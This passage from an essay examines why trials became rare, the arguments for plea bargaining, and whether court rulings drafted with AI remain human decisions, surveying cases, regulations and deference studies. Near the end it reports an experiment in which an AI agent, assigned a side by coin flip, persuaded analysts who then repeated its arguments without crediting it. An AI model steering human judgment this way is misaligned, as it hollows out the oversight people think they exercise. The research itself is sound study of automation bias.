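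A 1971 change in Connecticut law gave Heumann a second test by letting the lower courts hear many of the less serious felonies. The superior courts closed 5,213 cases in the year before the change and 3,004 in 1972–73, with the same 35 judges and 31 prosecutors. Even so, trials fell from 4.4 to 3.8 percent of outcomes.

Heumann concedes that this test has gaps, since the lower courts may have taken over the kinds of cases that used to go to trial, and judges may have spent the time they gained on civil cases. His figures also give some support to the view he is attacking, because the caseload more than doubled between 1966–67 and 1970–71 while the share of trials fell from 7.9 to 4.4 percent. A sharp rise in cases may well reduce the share of trials, even though a lighter workload does not seem to restore it.

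Historians disagree about how plea bargaining began. Brown cites George Fisher, who attributes its rise in nineteenth-century Massachusetts partly to growing caseloads, and Mike McConville and Chester Mirsky, who put more weight on changes in local politics and society in New York. *Plea Bargaining and Prohibition in the Federal Courts, 1908-1934* mentions another theory, that it grew out of the political machines that ran many American cities.

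Harsher sentencing laws, such as the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, can explain only the recent part of the decline. Johnson argues that modern sentencing reforms gave prosecutors more influence and contributed directly to larger trial penalties and more plea bargains. But Ortman reports that guilty pleas already produced between 70 and 90 percent of convictions in 17 of the 24 urban jurisdictions Raymond Moley examined in 1928.

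Judges and rule-makers also came to prefer cases that ended early. From the 1970s, businesses, politicians and many judges campaigned against what they regarded as too much litigation. Galanter called this campaign the "Thirty Years War". The rules for civil cases changed at about the time the number of trials began to fall. A 1983 amendment to the federal rules told judges they could discuss settlement at pretrial conferences, and three Supreme Court decisions in 1986 encouraged them to grant summary judgment.

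In criminal cases, official approval of plea bargaining came late, so it can hardly have started the practice, though it helped to keep it going. Bar associations, elite law schools and appeal courts opposed plea bargaining in the early twentieth century but could not stop it, according to *Plea Bargaining and Prohibition*. Criminal Legal News' *Trial Penalty* reports that the Supreme Court accepted the practice only in 1970, when it ruled in *Brady v. United States* that prosecutors could offer inducements to plead guilty. Individual lawyers seem to change in a similar way. In a later book, Heumann found that new prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges usually begin by disliking plea bargaining and end up indifferent to it or strongly in favor.

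In "Torture and Plea Bargaining" (1978), the legal historian John Langbein explained the rise of plea bargaining by comparing it to medieval torture. Medieval European courts could convict someone of a serious crime only if two eyewitnesses testified or the accused confessed. The rule protected innocent people, but it also prevented courts from convicting many who were plainly guilty. Rather than relax it, the courts tortured suspects into confessing. Langbein argued that something similar had happened to the jury trial. Lawyers and courts had added so many safeguards that it became, in words Ortman quotes, "absolutely unworkable as an ordinary dispositive procedure." Courts kept the safeguards and used plea bargaining to get confessions without a trial. Langbein did not think a longer sentence for refusing to confess was as bad as torture, but he regarded the difference as one of degree.

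Trials used to be quicker. Brown cites research on nineteenth-century New York, where a jury could decide several cases in a day without leaving the courtroom to deliberate. Modern evidence also supports Langbein's account. Heumann notes that in the late 1960s judges in Los Angeles and Baltimore could try a case largely by reading the transcript of an earlier hearing, and that trials ended 49 and 70 percent of cases there, respectively. People went to trial when trials were quick, although one scholar called these trials "a slow plea of guilty." Connecticut fits Langbein's account less well, because its courts with light caseloads had time for trials, even fairly elaborate ones, and still held few.

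If Langbein is even partly right, jury trials becoming rarer is connected to the right to a jury becoming stronger. Each new safeguard improves trials for the people who get them, but makes it harder for courts to offer everybody a trial.

Efficiency therefore only partly explains why most trials disappeared. Trials are expensive, and both sides can share the savings from avoiding one. But a thirty-year mandatory minimum is a penalty that legislators chose and prosecutors decide when to threaten, not an expense of holding a trial like jurors' pay. Saving time also can't have been the main reason for guilty pleas in a court that closed only 34 cases a year.

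### The case for bargaining

Lawyers and judges who work with plea bargains mostly approve of them, and their case is stronger than critics sometimes allow. Scott and Stuntz (1992), in *Plea Bargaining as Contract*, start from the rights each side holds. The defendant can make the prosecutor prove the case at trial, and the prosecutor can seek the maximum sentence. If each values the other's right more than their own, a trade makes both better off. Banning the trade would make the defendant's right less valuable, because he could no longer get anything for giving it up.

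Some rights, such as the right to vote, cannot legally be sold. Scott and Stuntz distinguish plea bargaining from vote selling because a person who sells a vote harms the rest of the electorate, whereas the two sides to a plea bargain bear most of its consequences themselves. They add that if plea bargaining were banned, courts would have many more trials to hold and would make them shorter and more casual than today's. They think defendants would rather have an elaborate trial that they can trade away than a casual one that they cannot.

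Scott and Stuntz answer the objection that a man facing ten years has no real choice. They compare him to a driver who runs out of fuel in the desert, where the only gas station charges a hundred dollars a gallon. American contract law enforces that sale, because the station did not empty the driver's tank and he is better off with the offer than without it. Likewise, they argue, a long sentence after trial may be unjust, but then the fault is in the sentence, not in the offer to avoid it.

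Scott and Stuntz make this argument on the condition that the prosecutor has not manipulated the sentence the defendant faces after trial. American law does not enforce that condition. Kentucky accused Paul Hayes of passing a forged check for $88.30, and the prosecutor offered him five years if he pleaded guilty. The prosecutor warned that he would otherwise add a charge of being a habitual criminal, which carried a mandatory life sentence. Hayes refused, the prosecutor added the charge, and Hayes got life. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Scott and Stuntz recognize that prosecutors have an incentive to manipulate sentences in this way, but they would address it with specific rules rather than a ban on plea bargains.

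Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar have a different reply, which applies even to honest prosecutors. A bargain adds to a defendant's choices only if he would otherwise have faced a trial, and many defendants would not even have been charged, because the prosecutor lacked the resources. This also weakens the comparison with selling votes. When a defendant at the top of the prosecutor's priority list pleads guilty, the threat of prosecution passes to the next person on it, who had no part in the deal.

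Plea bargaining may also be defensible because it sorts the guilty from the innocent. Friedman's *In Defense of Plea Bargaining* gives an example with a hundred defendants, 90 of them guilty. Trials reach the wrong verdict one time in ten, and a conviction brings 100 units of punishment. A guilty defendant therefore expects 90 units from a trial, and an innocent one expects 10. If the prosecutor offers 80, the guilty accept and the innocent refuse. The court holds ten trials instead of a hundred and convicts one innocent person, the same number as if it had tried everyone. It also punishes all the guilty, nine of whom would have been acquitted at trial.

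Friedman does not believe that the real system works like this. He thinks it delivers the savings but probably not the accuracy, because prosecutors want offers that everyone will accept. One way to make such offers is to threaten a heavier punishment at trial by adding charges. If the prosecutor in his example raised the punishment after trial from 100 units to 900, an innocent defendant would face an expected punishment of 90 at trial and would be wise to accept an offer of 80. Scott and Stuntz concede that innocent defendants are offered, and take, the same deals as guilty ones, though they argue that abolishing plea bargaining might make that problem worse.

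Both defenses assume that the expected result of a trial keeps plea bargains roughly fair. *Bargaining Outside the Shadow of Trial* (Bibas 2004) criticizes scholars, including Scott and Stuntz, for presuming that bargains mostly match what a trial would have produced, minus a discount. Even if Bibas is right, the defenders are correct that an innocent man who accepts two years has not made a mistake, given the odds and the sentences he faces, and neither has the lawyer who advises him to accept. But they have not shown that the people who set those sentences and choose the charges did so fairly.

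For criminal cases, the second premise should therefore say that defendants gave up their trials one at a time, usually for good reasons, but that legislators, prosecutors and judges set many of the terms, and each plea made the next easier to obtain. The original wording fits civil cases better, where trials are about as rare. Ortman points out that neither side in a civil case can usually force the other to settle, and that the expense of continuing puts pressure on both.

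## When a ruling drafted by a machine is still a human decision

When a plea bargain replaces a trial, everyone involved knows that no jury heard the case. A change in who writes a judge's rulings is much harder to see. Her signature looks the same whether a clerk or a language model wrote the draft, and whether she weighed the case or only read the last page. If she only read the last page, the ruling is a nominal human decision, meaning that a human signed it but did not reach it by weighing the case. The argument's fourth premise, that a human role can lose its content while its title and signature remain, depends on having some way to tell whether the judge weighed the case.

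### From searching to deciding

Judges can hand over their work in steps, from the search for relevant law to the decision itself. The table gives a real system for each step. The Brazilian and Chinese examples come from Ferrari and colleagues. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who helped draft her country's rules on AI in courts, but the account of China relies on published documents and other scholars' work. The American Arbitration Association is a private organization that runs arbitrations, in which the parties pay someone other than a judge to decide their dispute.

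| What the machine does | What the human still contributes | A system in use |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Reads the results and judges which cases matter | China's Same Type Case Reference system, which finds similar past judgments |
| Summarizes | Decides the case, partly from a condensed account of it | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which some Brazilian judges use on long case files |
| Sorts cases | Checks the grouping and decides the legal question | Athos, which groups similar appeals at Brazil's Superior Court of Justice |
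| Recommends an outcome | Accepts or rejects the recommendation | FaXin, a national AI model for China's courts |
| Drafts the ruling | Edits the draft, and may have chosen the outcome beforehand | ASSIS, at the state court of Rio de Janeiro |
| Decides, subject to sign-off | Approves, changes or replaces the decision | The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator |
| Decides alone | Writes the rules in advance and hears objections afterwards | Germany's fully automated tax assessments |

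The table is ordered by how much of the visible work the machine does, which can differ from how much it affects the result. Suppose a tenant's 300-page file includes one text message in which the landlord agreed to lower the rent. If the judge relies on an AI summary that leaves out the message, she may rule against the tenant even though she thinks carefully and writes the ruling herself. The tenant would have been better off with a judge who let a machine draft the whole ruling but then checked it against the file.

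Brazil shows why courts want drafting tools. Its courts had about 83.8 million open cases in 2023, and only about 12 percent of cases settle. The average judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or 8.6 final rulings per working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than an hour for each, before counting hearings and interim orders. American courts relieved similar pressure through pleas and settlements. Brazilian courts have to issue a ruling in most disputes, so they are trying to make rulings quicker to write. A judge in Rio can use ASSIS to draft a ruling from the case file and earlier decisions. The labor courts and the Superior Court of Justice have built similar tools.

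A March 2025 resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees most of the country's courts, allows AI drafts if a human reviews them, but judges may not use AI to determine the outcome or ask it what they should decide. Ferrari and colleagues explain that the judgment must stay "both formally and substantively human". This is hard to reconcile with a tool that drafts rulings from a case file, because a draft ruling has to name a winner. The rule makes sense if the judge picks the winner first and tells the tool. If she requests a draft without doing so, she receives a proposed outcome, which the resolution forbids her to ask for.

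In China, the number of cases has grown about thirtyfold since 1978, while the number of judges has grown only about threefold. Saving time is one aim of the courts' software, but Ferrari and colleagues report that the Same Type Case Reference system and FaXin are also partly meant to strengthen supervision of ordinary judges and limit their discretion. The results may be more modest than the publicity suggests. Shanghai's System 206, which helps judges check evidence in criminal cases, has been used mainly for simple, common ones, and studies suggest that it has not fully delivered what was promised.

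There is little evidence that any court lets a machine decide alone. The usual example is Xiao Zhi, a system in Hangzhou that analyzes filings, evaluates evidence and drafts documents. In one case it reportedly took a dispute from start to finish in under 30 minutes. Ferrari and colleagues describe it as able to decide e-commerce, product liability and copyright disputes, but they rely on brief secondary accounts. They also report that in some settings a human judge who disagrees with an AI ruling must explain why in writing, which implies that a human still reviews the ruling. The clearest cases of machines deciding alone are outside the courts. German tax offices can issue an assessment without any official looking at it, though the taxpayer can object and have a human reconsider it.

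American courts have moved more slowly, partly because no single body chooses software for the country's some 15,000 state and municipal courts. More than 50 courts were testing AI for tasks such as legal research and document review when Ferrari and colleagues wrote. Some courts have used AI in drafting without much of a plan. In October 2025 it emerged that two federal district judges had issued orders containing factual errors introduced by generative AI, and the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee called for firmer rules.

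### Four criteria for a human decision

No step in the table marks the point at which a decision stops being human, because a judge can use the same tool well or badly. It is more useful to ask about the person. A ruling seems to be someone's own decision if that person:

- knew the material;
- could have decided otherwise;
- sometimes does decide otherwise in cases of this kind;
- can give their own reasons.

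At a minimum, the judge should know the material well enough to notice if the draft ignores a party's main argument or misdescribes an important piece of evidence. Requiring her to read every page would be too strict, because a Brazilian judge with less than an hour per ruling would fail that test even without AI, as would many judges elsewhere. A summary can help her meet the minimum, as long as she goes back to the file on the points the parties dispute.

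A judge's freedom to decide otherwise depends on more than her legal powers. According to Ferrari and colleagues, FaXin alerts supervisors whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and the record feeds into her performance review. Her right to disagree is therefore more formal than effective, roughly like the right to demand a jury for a defendant facing a trial penalty. Some pressure to conform is ordinary, since higher courts overturn judges who stray too far from the law. But a higher court publishes reasons that the judge and the parties can read and dispute, whereas litigants in a FaXin case see only the final judgment, not how the system reached its recommendation.

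A record of disagreement is different from the other criteria because it is evidence about a judge's habits and cannot settle who made any particular ruling. A judge may agree with a draft because the draft is right. Suppose she signs 200 drafts in a row without changing a single outcome. If the machine gets 5 percent of outcomes wrong, and its mistakes are unrelated to each other, the chance that all 200 were right is about one in 28,000. She has almost certainly let mistakes through. If the machine gets only half a percent wrong, the chance is 37 percent, and her record shows very little. The criterion therefore works best with mediocre machines. It is also easy to game, since a judge could change a few words in every draft, or reverse one in fifty at random, without weighing any case. (How often people really do overrule machines is a question for experiments.)

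Reasons matter most for courts, because courts have to justify what they do to the person who loses. Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, thinks reasons are part of what makes a ruling judicial. In the abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), he argues that a court can bind the parties only if it has a justification that a human judge "has authored and can defend", and that AI cannot supply one because its outputs are correlations, not reasons about the particular case. That is a good objection to a risk score, from which a defendant learns only how people with similar records behaved. It is much less convincing for a language model, which can write several pages about the specific contract and invoice in a dispute.

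The stronger half of De Oliveira's claim is that somebody must be able to defend the reasons for a ruling. A judge can adopt reasons she did not write, as judges do whenever they accept one side's argument. A fair test is whether she could answer a question that the draft does not. A judge who had weighed the case could explain to the losing party why she believed the invoice and not the email, while one who had only signed the draft would have to reread it or ask the machine.

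Judge Kevin Newsom, of a US federal appeals court, is a useful test case because he did what Brazil forbids. In a 2024 insurance case, he asked ChatGPT and other models what "landscaping" ordinarily means, and then whether installing a ground-level trampoline counted as landscaping. He described the experiment in a separate opinion and discussed the benefits and drawbacks of asking. In a later case, he asked three models about another phrase, ten times each, and discussed how the answers varied. The answers in the trampoline case did not affect the outcome, because the court could resolve the appeal without defining the word. Still, Newsom meets all the criteria that apply to a single ruling. A ban on asking a model for its view is easy to state, but the danger is that a judge will depend on the answer.

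### A clerk, an arbitrator and some cases that do not exist

The most common defense of AI drafting is that judges have always signed other people's words. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls helping an arbitrator, Peter Reynolds, with a commercial dispute in 1999, while training as a lawyer in South Africa. Reynolds told him what he made of the dispute and how to frame the award, which is an arbitrator's ruling. Milo wrote a first draft, and Reynolds restructured it and made substantive edits. The losing company learned of Milo's role from Reynolds's itemized bill and went to court, claiming that Reynolds had delegated the decision to his clerk.

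South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award. The parties had agreed that Reynolds would have help, and the question was whether he had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". He clearly had, and the best evidence is that he formed his view before any draft existed. A judge who asks a machine for a draft before forming a view is in a weaker position, because she is checking an answer for mistakes instead of working out who should win, and it is easier to be lazy about checking.

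A judge who signs a clerk's draft without reading it also fails the criteria. That practice has a long history, which is a reason to worry about clerks as well as machines. The Canadian Judicial Council forbids judges to delegate their decisions to either an assistant or a computer program. But when a judge leaves a case to her clerk, a person has still read the file and thought about who should win, even though the judge should have done so herself.

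The AI arbitrator goes further than Reynolds did, because the machine works out an answer before the human finalizes one. The American Arbitration Association introduced it in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses, and has since opened it to commercial cases. According to the association's public guide, *AI Arbitrator*, the parties submit their arguments and evidence, and the AI summarizes them for the parties to check. The AI then sets out the main issues, which a human arbitrator edits. It analyzes those issues, takes the arbitrator's comments on the analysis and drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues.

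The American Arbitration Association's guide says the AI "does not make case decisions on its own", but under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties consent to have the AI make "a preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed and finalizes. The AI also picks that arbitrator from the association's list, though a party can get a different one by objecting on a permitted ground, such as bias.

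As written, the design does well. The arbitrator has the parties' submissions, and the parties have corrected the summaries, which they cannot do with a clerk's memo. The arbitrator may "approve, edit, or rewrite" any part of the draft, and the rules don't penalize a rewrite. The strongest feature is that the arbitrator comments on the issues and the analysis before there is a draft award to agree with.

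The low fee and the secrecy of the AI's work are more worrying. Filing a claim costs $2,500, which pays for both the association's administration and the human arbitrator. At $400 an hour, a plausible rate for an experienced construction lawyer, the fee would buy about six hours of work even if the association kept none of it. That may be enough for a dispute over one unpaid invoice, but not for a thick file of drawings and change orders. The parties also never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator changed anything, and the rules bar them from calling the arbitrator to testify. The association could answer much of the concern about secrecy by publishing how often its arbitrators change the outcome.

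There may not be much to publish yet. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced its first award by March 2026. The association reports savings of 35 percent or more in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time, but these are early results and may well rest on few cases. Both sides must agree to use the system, which makes it easier to defend than a judge's undisclosed use of AI.

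### The Quebec award

In April 2026 a Quebec court concluded that an arbitrator had not really decided his case. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning. The dispute, between an association of residential care providers and a Montreal health authority, concerned a clause that set a time limit for making claims. The arbitrator upheld the clause, citing one scholarly article, three court decisions and one earlier arbitration award, none of which existed. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases.

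Sookman (2026) reproduces long extracts from the judgment in translation. The health authority argued that the court needed expert testimony to find that the arbitrator had used AI. The court replied that in civil cases it needed only to find this more likely than not. Because every legal source the arbitrator relied on was fictitious, the court concluded that he had delegated his authority and abdicated his role in reviewing the result. It annulled the award and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

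The court was right to annul the award, but its evidence does not fully support its conclusion. The invented citations show that the arbitrator did not check what he signed, but not that a machine picked the winner. He might have read the file, decided that the time limit was valid and then asked a model to write up his view with supporting cases. He would then have known the material and made the choice, but he could not have defended the reasons he gave, because they rested on cases that did not exist. The award therefore certainly fails the criterion about reasons, but only probably fails the others.

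Even so, the case answers the conceptual question behind the fourth premise. A court treated a signed award from a properly appointed arbitrator as not his own decision, so the idea of a decision that is human in name only is coherent enough for judges to apply. The court also limited the idea, saying that a ruling with a few wrong references, or one in which AI played a small part, might survive, depending on how serious the fault was and whether it affected the result.

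### FJL v TGO

Three months later, a South African court considered similar evidence but did not reach the same conclusion. *FJL v TGO* (2026), in the High Court of South Africa, was about whether two children of divorced parents should stay at their private school. An acting judge had ordered that they should, even while their father tried to appeal. The father's lawyers then checked the citations in the judge's ruling and found errors. Some real cases had the wrong reference numbers, and some quotations came from other cases. The judge had also cited a case that did not exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five paragraphs.

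All three appeal judges left the children where they were. Two declined to discuss AI. The third, Justice Ingrid Opperman, wrote separately that AI was the most plausible explanation, certainly for the *Lubbe* case, but she did not find that the acting judge had used it. She thought it improper to question him privately, and he had not yet had a chance to explain himself to a professional body. She also wrote that judicial authority "must remain human, accountable and transparent". If she could have concluded that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the ruling breached the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his case. Because she made no such finding, these remarks do not bind later courts.

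Opperman's caution was reasonable, because most of the cases in the South African ruling were real and a tired judge with muddled notes could have produced some of the errors. In Quebec, by contrast, the arbitrator's reasoning had no genuine authority behind it. Opperman did not have to settle who had made the original decision, because she could decide the case again on appeal. She went through the evidence herself, applied real law and reached the same result, so the father got a human decision by appealing.

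India's Supreme Court has taken a much harder line. Opperman quotes its July 2026 judgment in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, which held that a ruling based on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law". Courts must set such a ruling aside even if it contains only "an iota" of fake material, whether or not that material affected the result. This rule is easy to apply because nobody has to work out who made the decision. But it catches the wrong cases, because it would cancel a conscientious judge's ruling over one false citation trusted from a lawyer's brief while allowing a ruling written entirely by a machine if the citations were accurate.

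### What the law requires

The best-known rule against purely automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Lending and hiring decisions are typical examples. The word "solely" might seem to let an organization escape the rule by having a person sign each decision. EU data protection authorities have tried to close this gap with guidance that says token involvement does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, which is close to requiring that the reviewer could have decided otherwise.

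The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how her score worked. SCHUFA replied that the bank had made the decision, but a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost every case. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would be responsible under Article 22, since the agency could say it did not decide and the bank could say a human did.

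By the same reasoning, if a judge nearly always follows an AI's recommendation, the recommendation could count as the decision. However, the ruling concerned private contracts, and the court has not applied it to judges. Article 22 does allow automated decisions with a person's explicit consent, where they are necessary for a contract, or where EU or national law authorizes them with suitable safeguards. Germany's automated tax assessments rest on a law of that kind, and a legislature could in principle authorize automated small-claims rulings in the same way, subject to the separate right to a fair trial.

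Britain has loosened the rule it inherited from the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions that do not rely on sensitive data such as health records, provided that people can find out about the decision, challenge it and get a human to intervene. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This phrase is better than "solely" alone, but ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, and a government with a large backlog of cases would have an obvious interest in defining it loosely.

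The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if courts use it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. The same goes for similar tools in arbitration and mediation, but not for purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments. High-risk systems must keep logs and allow for effective human oversight. The people overseeing them must be able to override the output and must be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Act's preamble adds that final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity", but a preamble only guides interpretation. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as these.

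The United States has no general equivalent. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Court policies on generative AI mostly take the same approach. West Virginia's judicial commission, for example, lets judges use AI for research but not to decide the outcome of a case.

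All these rules depend on what the reviewer actually thought, or at least did. They would be easy to obey on paper. For example, a bank could send every loan refusal to an employee who has full authority to reverse it but only ninety seconds to review it.

### The problem of proof

Both the Quebec award and the South African ruling came under suspicion because of invented citations. Such mistakes are still common. Ferrari and colleagues cite a database that by January 2026 listed more than 600 American legal decisions involving AI fabrications, most famously in lawyers' filings. But these mistakes are a poor long-term guide to who is deciding cases, because a drafting tool that looks up each case in a legal database before citing it will seldom cite a fake one. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the difficulty of detecting too much reliance on AI without such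 glaring errors.

Punishing fake citations also gives judges the wrong incentive. A judge who fears embarrassment can check twenty references in an hour, never open the evidence, and still issue a ruling that looks perfect. Better models could make rulings more accurate while making delegation harder to detect, so improving the technology may not solve the problem.

Litigants have few other ways to find out. *The right to a human judge*, an analysis by Milo's law firm, Webber Wentzel, argues that South Africa's constitution contains such a right but that it is difficult, if not impossible, to enforce. Courts keep judges' deliberations confidential and presume that judges honor their oath unless there is strong evidence against it. The drafts and notes that might supply that evidence are also confidential, whereas Reynolds's opponents had his bill as evidence.

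These protections let judges test ideas and change their minds without having to defend every abandoned draft, and they keep losing parties from searching those drafts for grounds to appeal. Official guidance has mostly extended the same privacy to judges' use of AI. In England and Wales, judges generally do not have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, and New Zealand's guidance explicitly states that they need not disclose using a chatbot. By contrast, the Council of Europe's December 2025 guidelines give parties a right to know which parts of a ruling generative AI assisted with. Webber Wentzel knows of no binding rule anywhere that requires judges to disclose this, although South Africa's draft policy reportedly would.

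Disclosure would help, but a judge can truthfully report that she used AI for a first draft without revealing whether she thought about the case. Computer records could show more, such as whether she opened the evidence, how long she spent on it and what she changed. These records are not hard to keep, since FaXin already timestamps every action a judge takes. But FaXin's record is used in her performance review, which discourages the disagreement that would show she was deciding for herself.

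## How closely judges and officials follow machine recommendations

American judges have for years received machine advice called pretrial risk scores, which predict whether an arrested person will commit a crime or miss a court date if released before trial. Dozens of jurisdictions use the best-known tool, the Public Safety Assessment. It turns a person's age and criminal history into scores. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation, such as release without bail, and the judge decides whether to follow it.

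Judges in Kentucky followed the scores less closely over time, whereas they should have followed them more closely if people who keep the final say gradually stop using it.

### Judges and risk scores

Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, described in The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Judges, Stevenson said, "were going back to their prior ways." *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports a similar pattern in Virginia, where scores meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison lost influence over time.

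One likely reason is that judges get blamed when a defendant they release commits a serious crime, but hardly anyone hears about a defendant who stayed in jail and would have behaved well if released. Kentucky elects its judges, so a judge's next opponent may bring up the crime. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* attributes judges' reluctance to follow the scores to this kind of political pressure.

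Other things may have changed in Kentucky over those years, so randomized trials are better evidence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 1,891 bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah. In both places, chance determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. The researchers knew its recommendation either way, so they could count how often judges agreed with recommendations they had not seen. The table gives shares of all cases, with the agreement rates calculated from the trials' figures.

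| | Wisconsin, not shown | Wisconsin, shown | Utah, not shown | Utah, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

Judges in Wisconsin who saw the recommendation agreed with it three-quarters of the time, but they would have agreed 70 percent of the time without seeing it, so most of this agreement was not deference. Showing them the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one decision in eighteen, and the effect in Utah was about the same size.

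The assessment was harsher than the judges in Wisconsin and more lenient than the judges in Utah, and in both places the judges mostly kept to their own practice. When Utah judges saw a recommendation to release someone without bail, they still demanded bail 72 percent of the time. They did so even though their working conditions should encourage deference, since they decided from files, without a hearing or lawyers, and often had little more than the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer.

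Seeing the assessment did not make the Wisconsin judges more accurate. With or without it, they predicted missed court dates and violent crime better than the assessment would have alone. If they had always followed it, they would have demanded bail from more people who did not need it.

Research on risk scores is the best evidence against the fourth premise. *Man and machine* concludes that the scores have at most a very modest effect and that the research does not suggest judges rely on them too much. Anyone who thinks judges will accept whatever a computer recommends has to explain why judges have not done so with risk scores.

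The trials may underestimate how much judges would respond to recommendations if they saw one in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more responsive as she sees recommendations more often. If judges behave this way, a trial that shows recommendations in only half of cases would produce too low an estimate. The paper does not establish that they do, and the fading effects in Kentucky and Virginia are evidence against it.

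A more serious limitation is that a risk score is very different from a draft ruling. A score comes with no argument that might persuade a judge who disagrees with it. Disagreeing also takes no extra work, because the judge has to enter a bail decision anyway, while a judge who rejects a draft ruling has to write another one or at least instruct the machine to.

### Advice with an argument attached

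Language models can argue for their recommendations. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study a data set and recommend whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, according to the company's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). At four points in the analysis, there were two defensible ways to proceed. A coin flip, which the analysts did not know about, determined which one the agent would favor, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

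The analysts went with the agent's choice 86 percent of the time, where 50 percent would have meant no influence. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was weaker, at 17 percentage points, and could be due to chance. But its preferences on the four earlier decisions predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could resist the agent's advice about the conclusion and still reach the conclusion it favored through earlier choices it had influenced. A judge who works from an AI summary runs the same risk.

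Forming a view first did not protect the analysts much. Among those who had already taken a side, the direction the agent leaned changed the chance of switching by 53 percentage points. Some judges also rely on deciding first. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) describes a federal judge in Texas, Xavier Rodriguez, who sometimes reaches his judgment and then has AI draft the ruling. His method is probably safer than the analysts' because he gives the machine a conclusion to write up, whereas their agent argued with them. A judge who decides first and then asks a model for an opinion is closer to the analysts' situation.

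The 86 percent figure does not mean the analysts were careless. Both options were reasonable, so accepting the agent's choice was not a mistake, and the analysts might have rejected a bad one. Judges also face parties who will complain and higher courts that may overturn them. Still, who decides matters most when both sides have a respectable argument.

The analysts also gave poor accounts of their own reasoning. More than half thought the final recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated points the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Most of them would have passed a test of human decision-making that checked only whether people could give reasons.

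*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions chosen so that the AI's answer would be wrong. Participants could decline to answer, but hardly anyone did when AI was available. Those with AI were right about a third as often as those without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones made them more careful, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

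The participants were not judges, and the questions were designed to trip them up. But courts have an equivalent of answering "I don't know", because a judge who remains unsure must rule against the side with the burden of proof. If a fluent draft makes her feel sure, she may find for a plaintiff whose evidence she would otherwise have thought too weak.

Expertise helps people resist wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but the experts abandoned correct judgments after wrong advice at a rate of 7 percent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors worse. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The 7 percent and the analysts' 86 percent measure different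 things, but a difference makes sense. A pathologist can look at the sample again and see that the advice is wrong, whereas the agent's choice was not wrong, so the analysts had no error to find in their data.

The largest study of judges themselves, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. Most received an AI assistant and training in how to use it. The rest received either the assistant and a general course on technology and law, or the course alone. In nearly 60 percent of the logged prompts, judges asked for an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, they asked the assistant to carry out something they had apparently already decided. In the remaining fifth, they handed over central parts of judging, such as assessing the right decision, supplying the reasoning or writing an order with little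 input from them.

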